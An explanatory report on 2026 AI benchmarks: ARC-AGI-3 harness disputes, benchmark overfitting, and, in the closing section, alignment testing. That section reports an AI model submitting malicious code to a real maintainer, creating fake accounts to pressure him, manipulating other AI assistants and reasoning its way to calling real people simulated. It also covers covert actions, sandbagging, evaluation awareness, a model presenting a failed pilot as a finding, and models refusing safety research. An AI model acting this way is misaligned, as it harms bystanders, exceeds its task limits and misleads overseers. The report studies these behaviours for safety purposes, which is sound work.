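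Domain-specific overfitting happens when developers prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. For example, they might train it on many generated lookalikes or build a harness around strategies that suit this type of game. Hidden games expose task-specific overfitting but may not expose domain-specific overfitting, since good preparation for the genre should help with hidden games too. By the definitions of Whiteson and colleagues, this preparation counts as overfitting only because the Foundation wants to measure how well systems handle unfamiliar tasks of any sort. It would be sensible for someone who just wanted a program that plays ARC-AGI-3.

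Before the launch, the Foundation had researchers build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, called ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. With the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the results varied enormously from game to game:

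| Game | Opus 4.6 without the harness | Opus 4.6 with the Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Foundation concluded that the model could read the grid and use the controls, because changing the harness alone raised its score from 0% to 97.1%. That seems right. The Foundation also concluded that a harness's results on games its designers have seen do not carry over to unseen ones. But TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had seen, so the harness apparently did carry over to at least one new game. The results fit erratic transfer better than no transfer, though two games picked as illustrations can't show how often each outcome occurred.

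### Why models failed at first

At launch in March 2026, the highest official score was 0.5%, by Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports that these two newer models did no better on the semi-private set, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of the two models' replays and reasoning records to find out why.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but never connected it with a goal. In the painting game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one key rotated the container and another applied paint. It never inferred that it should use them to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

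The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, including Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout and wasted actions on ideas that fit Breakout. Broad training hurt performance in these cases because a slight visual resemblance was enough to trigger the wrong strategy.

Some successes were accidental. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted clicking as teleporting its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets and got no further. As with reaching the coin in CoinRun, finishing the first level did not show whether the model had understood the game correctly.

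### The public games fall first

By July, developers were getting very high scores on the public games with custom harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harness called Schema, which has a model write a game's rules as a program. The model checks the program's predictions against what happens in the game, corrects the program, and uses it to plan. In effect, the model builds its own version of the forward model that the video game competition supplied to its planning entries.

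NVIDIA (2026) went on to complete all 183 public levels with AVO, an agent system with a long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. These scores are all from the public set:

| Model and harness | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with two OpenAI settings switched on | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Schema | 95.35% |
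| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with Schema | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5, with AVO | 100% |

Reruns raised the Schema results, because games that scored below 80 were run again with a stronger model or setting and the higher score counted. More importantly, anyone can study these 25 games, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of performance on unseen ones. The AVO result is somewhat more informative than the others, because NVIDIA had built the system to speed up software for its graphics chips and says it changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation. The agent is therefore less likely to have depended on tricks for this genre, but only a run on hidden games could show whether it did.

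### The dispute over memory

On the semi-private games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. This was a record, but it puzzled OpenAI, whose model had already finished a Pokémon game and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the official harness, which handled memory differently from the company's own products in two ways:

1. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn.
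2. The harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about its last 42 frames.

OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarizes older material. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, and argues that tests should match how people use its models.

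The Foundation had planned its official test for systems that nobody had specially prepared. Every model got no tools and the same short prompt, which told it to play and try to win. The Foundation compares the models to people who walk into its testing center knowing nothing about the games, and argues that a truly general system will not need outside help tailored to the task.

That comparison favors OpenAI on memory. The people in the testing center remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and letting a model keep its reasoning gives it no information about the games. But the comparison also supports the Foundation's objection to harnesses like Schema, whose designers worked out in advance how a player should investigate a game.

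Chollet made roughly this distinction in his reply, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings open to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said that letting companies use different settings might make comparisons less fair, but that this was acceptable if the Foundation reported the settings and costs. The official test may already have been unequal, since it possibly used an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's already had.

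That headline compares scores from two different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the public set. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% presumably comes from the semi-private set, because it quadrupled the previous record, which was Sol's 7.8% on that set. Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games with the same harness as its 7.8% run, so it would probably have scored well below 38.3% on the games that Opus 5 played.

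### GPT-6 Astra and the December results

In September the Foundation tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Both tests used the semi-private games. The settings for reasoning effort control how much the model thinks before it acts:

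| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points under the standard harness, but effort hardly mattered with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from how it kept the record of play.

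OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin objects that the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. The adapter supplied no strategy for the games, and Astra did all of the playing, so the headline that the score came from the harness "not the model" overstates the harness's role.

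ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state, much as Schema had forced earlier models to do. But Astra cost far more than the human testers. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation had paid testers roughly $13 to $16 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

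The Foundation released further results on December 4. This table brings together the official scores over the year, leaving out all public-set results:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
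| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking can depend on the harness. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of both of its rivals, and Gemini 4 Argon is more than 20 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. When Gemini and GPT each use their own adapter, they score within three points of each other. The standard harness is better for comparing how models cope under identical conditions, including how well they choose what to write down. Scores with an adapter are a better guide to what a customer of one company can expect.

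The two leaderboard columns may not stay distinct for long. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted in April that commercial models would absorb the most general harness ideas, as they had absorbed step-by-step reasoning, once an outside technique. Keeping the reasoning between moves is already a standard setting. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, one of the Duke harness's developers, and co-authors won the contest's 2026 prize for papers with a method based on the idea behind that harness. The method gives a model its complete history and lets it search the history with code.

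### The offline contest

The Foundation's prize contest has different rules from the official tests. Entrants submit a whole system, which has to work offline on limited hardware, and they can prepare for ARC-AGI-3 as much as they like. To collect a prize, they have to publish their code. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

Tufa Labs had already led at the end of June with a program called "The Duck", which ARC Prize (2026) describes as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. The team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, then in third place, had built a framework with many optional extras, and its best run had all of them switched off. Murad also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results,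 as the Foundation had intended when it made the hidden games different.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, whose agents test ideas about a game's rules by trying short batches of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that they can consult after the model's working memory fills up. The system scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, where the scores are public but the games are not. This score isn't directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final result, because contestants can adjust their entries after seeing their leaderboard scores.

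Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so the entry had to learn each one during play. But the entry was designed for this benchmark, and one version used weights from additional reinforcement learning. By the Foundation's definition, such a score can reflect domain-specific overfitting even though the games were hidden.

### General ability or practice on similar games?

The 2026 results are much better than those from the spring, when leading models could barely play. They also suggest that models can succeed in such games without memorizing them, since GPT-6 Astra nearly matched the human baseline across 55 games that the Foundation had withheld and designed to differ from the public ones. A small leak is possible because developers' servers had been receiving the semi-private games since March, but offline entries also scored highly, which suggests that AI systems can learn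 such games without a leak.

Part of the steep rise comes from squaring efficiency in the score, which turns a fourfold improvement in efficiency into a sixteenfold improvement in score. Another part comes from better memory, at least in the adapter results. Neither explains why Astra did so much better than Sol with the standard harness. For that gap, the open question is what OpenAI's training contained.

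One possibility is that Astra became better at exploring, forming theories and planning. Some evidence from outside the benchmark supports this. Sol, the earlier model, had already beaten a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after Sol's training data ended. The organizers also think the same abilities are behind recent AI proofs in mathematics. But Slay the Spire 2 is only one game, and it has a well-known predecessor. Success in mathematics may also depend on abilities other than those needed to learn a new game.

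Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained Astra on many generated puzzle games. Developers had known the format since July 2025, when the Foundation released three games in a preview, and they could have generated games with far more varied mechanics than those in the public set. The Foundation's rule against special preparation can't prevent this, because companies keep their training data secret.

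Both possibilities predict a high score on the hidden games, so outsiders can't use the score to decide between them. The Foundation noticed Gemini 3's use of the color codes only because it could read the model's reasoning. The provider adapter preserves Astra's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, so similar evidence might go unnoticed. Contest entries are easier to inspect because their code is public, but their developers deliberately prepared them for ARC-AGI-3.

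The result would still have value if Astra had practiced on similar games. The XLand agent trained on a vast number of generated games and learned something it could reuse in hand-made ones. With or without such practice, Astra can learn an unfamiliar, turn-based grid game in about as few actions as a capable human tester, provided it can remember its own play. If it did practice on thousands of similar games, however, it is much less certain that it would do equally well in an unfamiliar kind of task.

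ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Every ARC-AGI-3 game is deterministic and has a fixed goal, while problems outside games often have neither property. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will include tasks that require systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

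## Language-model benchmarks: what high scores predict about new tasks

AI companies usually announce a new language model with a table of its scores on a dozen or more benchmarks, from exam questions to programming tasks. Outsiders can't see what the model was trained on, so they are as uncertain about the whole table as they were about GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The simplest worry is that developers have reused the same test questions until their systems fit those questions and little else. Image-recognition researchers had this worry in the 2010s, and it proved mostly unfounded.

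### Can a test set wear out?

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to collect new test photographs, and did the same for CIFAR-10, a similar collection of small pictures. They ran a wide range of existing models on the old and new tests. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order.

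The top models lost the least accuracy on the new tests. They came out of the longest tuning, so one would expect them to have lost the most if reuse had caused the drops. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with 1.7. Suppose new accuracy is 1.1 times old accuracy minus 20 points (the 20 is invented). A model that scored 70% on the old test gets 57% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% gets 68%. Both scores are much lower, but the better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, which hurt every model. The top three entries in the 2014 video game contest had also kept their order on the secret games while winning less often.

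Contests on the website Kaggle provide a second check. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest, while a hidden part decides the final ranking (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared results on the two parts in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

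One exception was a contest about detecting the Higgs boson, in which a team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team led the public ranking but came eighth in the final one. It still beat almost all of the nearly 2,000 participants, so even deliberate tuning to the public data did limited damage.

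Test size probably explains much of this. Suppose a team tries a thousand variants of a program, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that scores best. If the variants make their mistakes independently, luck will raise the best score to about 91% on a test of 10,000 images, but to about 98% on a test of 100 questions. Reusing a test is therefore riskier when the test is small, such as the 30 questions set each year for the AIME, an American school mathematics contest.

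These older studies covered systems that mostly learned from a fixed set of training examples. ImageNet models had roughly the same training data, so a better score usually meant a better model. Language models learn from much of the internet and whatever else their developers add, so one model may have trained on far more material similar to a test than another.

### Practicing the questions or the kind of question

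A model may have already seen the test questions, which researchers call contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews the ways this happens. Some popular benchmarks have ended up directly in training data. Developers can search for and remove exact copies, but that misses paraphrased questions and practice sets derived from the benchmark.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more careful check. Researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and reworded versions of the same task.

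Such a check can rule out copied questions but not practice on the same kind of task. Those 1,535 tasks are meant to make a model better at long jobs on a computer's command line, and Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the comparison, tests command-line work. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as cheating. A student who works through old exam papers gets better at the exam. But if only one of two students had the papers, their scores are a less reliable guide to which of them is more able.

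Their experiment compared several dozen openly available language models of different sizes, some from before November 2023 and some from after. They used two well-known tests, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. It went roughly like this:

1. They tested every model as it was. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones did better.
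2. They gave every model the same additional training on practice questions of the relevant kind.
3. They tested every model again. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones, and most of the newer models' advantage was gone.

In a hypothetical example, an older model's score might rise from 40% to 52% and a newer model's from 50% to 53%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, which suggests that the newer model had already had most of the practice.

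The format of the questions mattered too. On two other tests, which didn't use MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models had no clear advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in that format, the newer models scored higher than the older ones.

The correction removed an advantage that came from preparation, and models trained with more computation still scored higher afterwards. The result isn't evidence that later models have stopped improving. The models tested are now old, and the method only works for benchmarks with suitable practice material. Outsiders could apply it to the leading commercial models only through whatever fine-tuning the companies allow. Still, unequal preparation is the main reason the reassuring result from ImageNet doesn't carry over, since rankings are only reliable when competitors have prepared to a similar degree. The ARC Prize Foundation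 suspected this kind of practice on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

### One general factor, or many training targets?

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which suggests that the benchmarks measure related skills. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was nearly as strong for pairs of benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming (0.68), as for pairs from the same category (0.79).

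Some of that agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations for this reason. Similarly, sixteen-year-olds both read and run better than six-year-olds, even though reading and running are different abilities.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation. It looks like a measure of general capability, because its twelve largest weights were all positive and fairly even, between 0.19 and 0.30, even though the benchmarks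 ranged from graduate-level science to video games.

The first component explains a lot for one number, but it leaves half of the variation in scores unexplained. The second component was of borderline statistical significance, and the others were no larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be good at operating a computer and bad at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this as the profile of Claude models. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

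The exact share of variance shouldn't carry much weight. Many models had no score on many benchmarks, and the analysis estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one factor would explain so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all. A company that trained its model separately for mathematics, programming and office work would see those scores rise together in either world, but its score on a task it hadn't thought of would rise only in the deep world.

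Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which models do well across benchmarks because developers train them for many separate skills. Heavy spending on specialized training data also supports this view, though perhaps not strongly, since that training might generalize well too. Similarly, scores on different games in the Atari suite may have been correlated partly because the algorithms were so alike.

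A single number also leaves out differences that matter to a user. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

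Epoch AI proposes telling the two worlds apart by finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make models look less general than they are. Three recent tests come close to this proposal, though their tasks were chosen in quite different ways.

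### New games written by a model

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), Verma, Huang and colleagues introduced gg-bench, which can produce new games on demand. A language model describes a new game in words, then writes the code for it. A reinforcement learning agent trains by playing the game against itself. The language model under test reads the rules, the current position and the legal moves, and plays against that agent.

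Ordinary language models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 7% to 9% of their games, while reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won 31% to 36%. The reasoning models also scored higher on most mathematics and programming tests, so in this case higher scores on familiar benchmarks went with more wins in new games.

The low win rates are harder to interpret. The opponent had practiced each game, while the language model was seeing it for the first time, so a person might lose most of these games as well. All of the models tested are far behind those of late 2026. A more lasting limitation is that a language model wrote the games and may have mostly recombined ideas from games it had read about.

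### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI also tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees, and a score is the share of those standards that a model's work met.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October with 65%. The paper counts that score as a failed task, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was studying. The AIs generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis,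 than on work that called for judgment.

By November both companies had newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which nearly tied on Epoch AI's index. But on the work tasks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

Seventeen points is a big difference between models with nearly the same index score, but it is an average over only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, which is a guess, the standard error of that average is 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points. Fable 5.2's lead would then probably be real, though its size would be quite uncertain. The tasks also reflect Epoch AI's kind of work, so the difference might not be the same at a law firm or a hospital.

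The tasks came from the staff's own work, which is a better basis for estimating usefulness than a collection of known failures. Epoch AI made one exception, removing a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in a single try. That makes sense if the aim is to track what remains to be automated, but it lowers the average score. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the average could stay at 65% for years while models take over most of the work.

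### Easy questions, asked again and again

To look for model failures, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in a family share the same logic but differ in their details. The researchers asked each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, a total of 16 correct answers.

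The last column of this table is an added calculation. It shows what the 16-in-a-row figure would be if a model's mistakes fell at random, which is the single-try accuracy multiplied by itself 16 times:

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | If mistakes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
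| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Much of the drop from the single-try score is expected, because a model that makes occasional mistakes is less likely to get 16 answers right in a row than to get one right. The models still scored much higher than they would have if their mistakes were random, because they tend to fail on the same questions each time.

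That regularity would be more useful if one could predict which questions those are. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. When one of the 12 best models had any failure in a family, it was usually on just one question, and the model got the other three right on every try. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and models rarely failed the other three. Success on three versions of a task is therefore weaker evidence about the fourth than one might think, even when the fourth looks no harder to a person.

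On the 136 original questions, one from each family, individual human answers were right 90.8% of the time, below the single-try scores of the best models. If people's mistakes were random too, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. They would probably do better than that, but Kelly and colleagues never gave people the repeated test, so it's unclear whether the best models are less consistent than a person.

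The way the researchers chose questions further limits the results. They kept a question only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. Selecting questions by a model's failures can make equally good models score very differently. For example, if two models each get 95% of 1,000 easy questions right, with unrelated mistakes, then on the 50 questions the first model fails, it scores 0% while the second still scores about 95%.

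Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are not a sample of everyday ones. They point out that 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after question collection ended, so the questions weren't selected using most of these models' own mistakes. But new models may share their predecessors' weaknesses. By the time the researchers were writing the variants, the panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Questions that exposed weaknesses specific to Google's or Anthropic's models therefore had more chances to get into the exam, which could explain part of OpenAI's lead.

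Researchers can look for tasks that people find easy without choosing the ones models fail. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that a test of human-level vision should establish what people can solve independently of how models perform. Its 2,876 questions still exposed consistent weaknesses in models. Scores from such a test can be used to estimate average accuracy on similar visual tasks. Scores on Google's exam are better suited to finding out what models still get wrong. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on that exam, and more reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

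GPT-6.2 Astra was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Google's exam and well behind it on Epoch AI's work tasks. Refusals and cut-off answers account for only about 3 points of Fable's shortfall on the exam. The reversal fits a pattern Epoch AI had found in much earlier Claude models, which were strong at agent work and weak at vision. Two tests are too few to show that the pattern has lasted, but a buyer who relied on the models' near-tie in the index would have missed a large difference on both tests.

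## Alignment tests: does good behavior in many scenarios carry over?

An alignment suite puts a model in many staged situations and records what it does. One scenario might offer a shortcut that the instructions forbid, and another might give the model a chance to hide a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting its limits. As with tests of ability, developers hope that a model that behaves well in many scenarios will also behave well in others.

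### Why conduct is harder to certify than ability

A program that beats strong players in a hundred games of chess can play chess. It can't have won them all by luck, and it can't have faked the skill. A claim about conduct is usually a claim that a model won't do something, and a clean record only puts a ceiling on how often it does. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent runs, its true rate on such tasks is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence:

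- 300 clean runs: 3 / 300 = 1%
- 3 million clean runs: 3 / 3,000,000 = one in a million

A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 incidents in a million jobs, and the upper bound applies only to jobs like the ones in the test. UK AISI distinguishes capability tests, which measure what a model can do, from alignment tests, which have to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. The institute considers the latter a much harder scientific problem.

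People also disagree about what counts as good behavior. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. Both would get a perfect score on a suite that measured only sabotage. A company that wanted the work done might still call the refusals a failure, while someone else might call them caution.

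Models can also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that they are probably being tested. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, but it can limit its good behavior to situations that look like tests. This can happen without scheming, because training may have taught the model to be careful in those situations, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of going for the coin.

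### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems, tried to train a kind of misconduct out of two reasoning models and then checked whether the improvement carried over. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), deals with "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training used a short written set of principles against acting covertly or deceiving people, and had two stages:

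1. The model works through practice scenarios with the principles in view. The researchers select good responses and train the model to reason and act in the same way without seeing the text.
2. The model attempts scenarios without the text, and a second model that can see the principles grades the results. Reinforcement learning makes highly graded behavior more likely.

The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that they had chosen to be very unlike the training scenarios. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. For the smaller o4-mini, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

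This is the best evidence here that good conduct can generalize. A model that had only memorized the right response to each practice scenario should have improved very little on such different tests, but o3's rate fell by a factor of about 30. The same collaboration designed the training and chose the tests, so this was system-centric generalization in Chollet's terms. Still, the tests differed from the training much more than new CoinRun levels differ from old ones.

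The training did not eliminate covert actions. They still occurred at a rate of 0.4%, and Schoen and colleagues found further misbehavior when they searched for it more aggressively. They also noticed that the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be an alignment test. When they altered this reasoning and let the model continue from there, covert actions became rarer if the model reasoned that it was in a test and more common if it didn't. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing tests.

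### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, a test of hacking skill went wrong and showed how a model treated real people. UK AISI had given several models a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model tries to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and some safety filters off because it wanted to see everything the models could do.

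Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way in through public software projects and chose one run by a person who had nothing to do with the challenge. It submitted malicious code to the project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the organizers had invented them.

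UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### What the model said and what it did

One explanation for the attack is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake about who was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. The original test had used compaction to summarize the model's earlier work, so the researchers could change what the model knew by editing the summary:

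1. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. In some runs, they let the model carry on with the task, while another AI system made up realistic results for its actions.
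4. In other runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its behavior did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

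The prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, but the facts alone never did, even though Mythos 5, when asked, could work out from them that the attack was wrong. This may be partly because the models often didn't consider whether it was wrong. Across the models that attacked in the replay, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, although that was the actual year. In some answers, it argued circularly that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never send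 anyone to attack one.

The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions allowed a model to finish its task. They had no detailed information about the training, so this is a guess. They judged for themselves which arguments were invalid and had another model count them, so the percentages are approximate.

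The fairly narrow lesson for alignment tests is that a model's answers about harm may not show how it will act. A direct question prompts a model to consider harm and nothing else, while a model in the middle of a long task has a goal to reach and may never raise the matter. Mythos 5 would have scored well on questions about right and wrong in the same situations where it kept attacking. Claude Opus 5.5 did act in line with its answers, since it said that the attack would cause harm and never attacked. But the answers alone would not have distinguished the two models.

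The size of the gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question they are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on.

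### A hundred new scenarios

The replay covers a single situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated ones. Each scenario set a hacking challenge with a permitted target and started with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded whether the model turned on an outsider instead, and how far it got. The table gives the share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, along with the main reason models gave in their reasoning when they did not go through with an attack:

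| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
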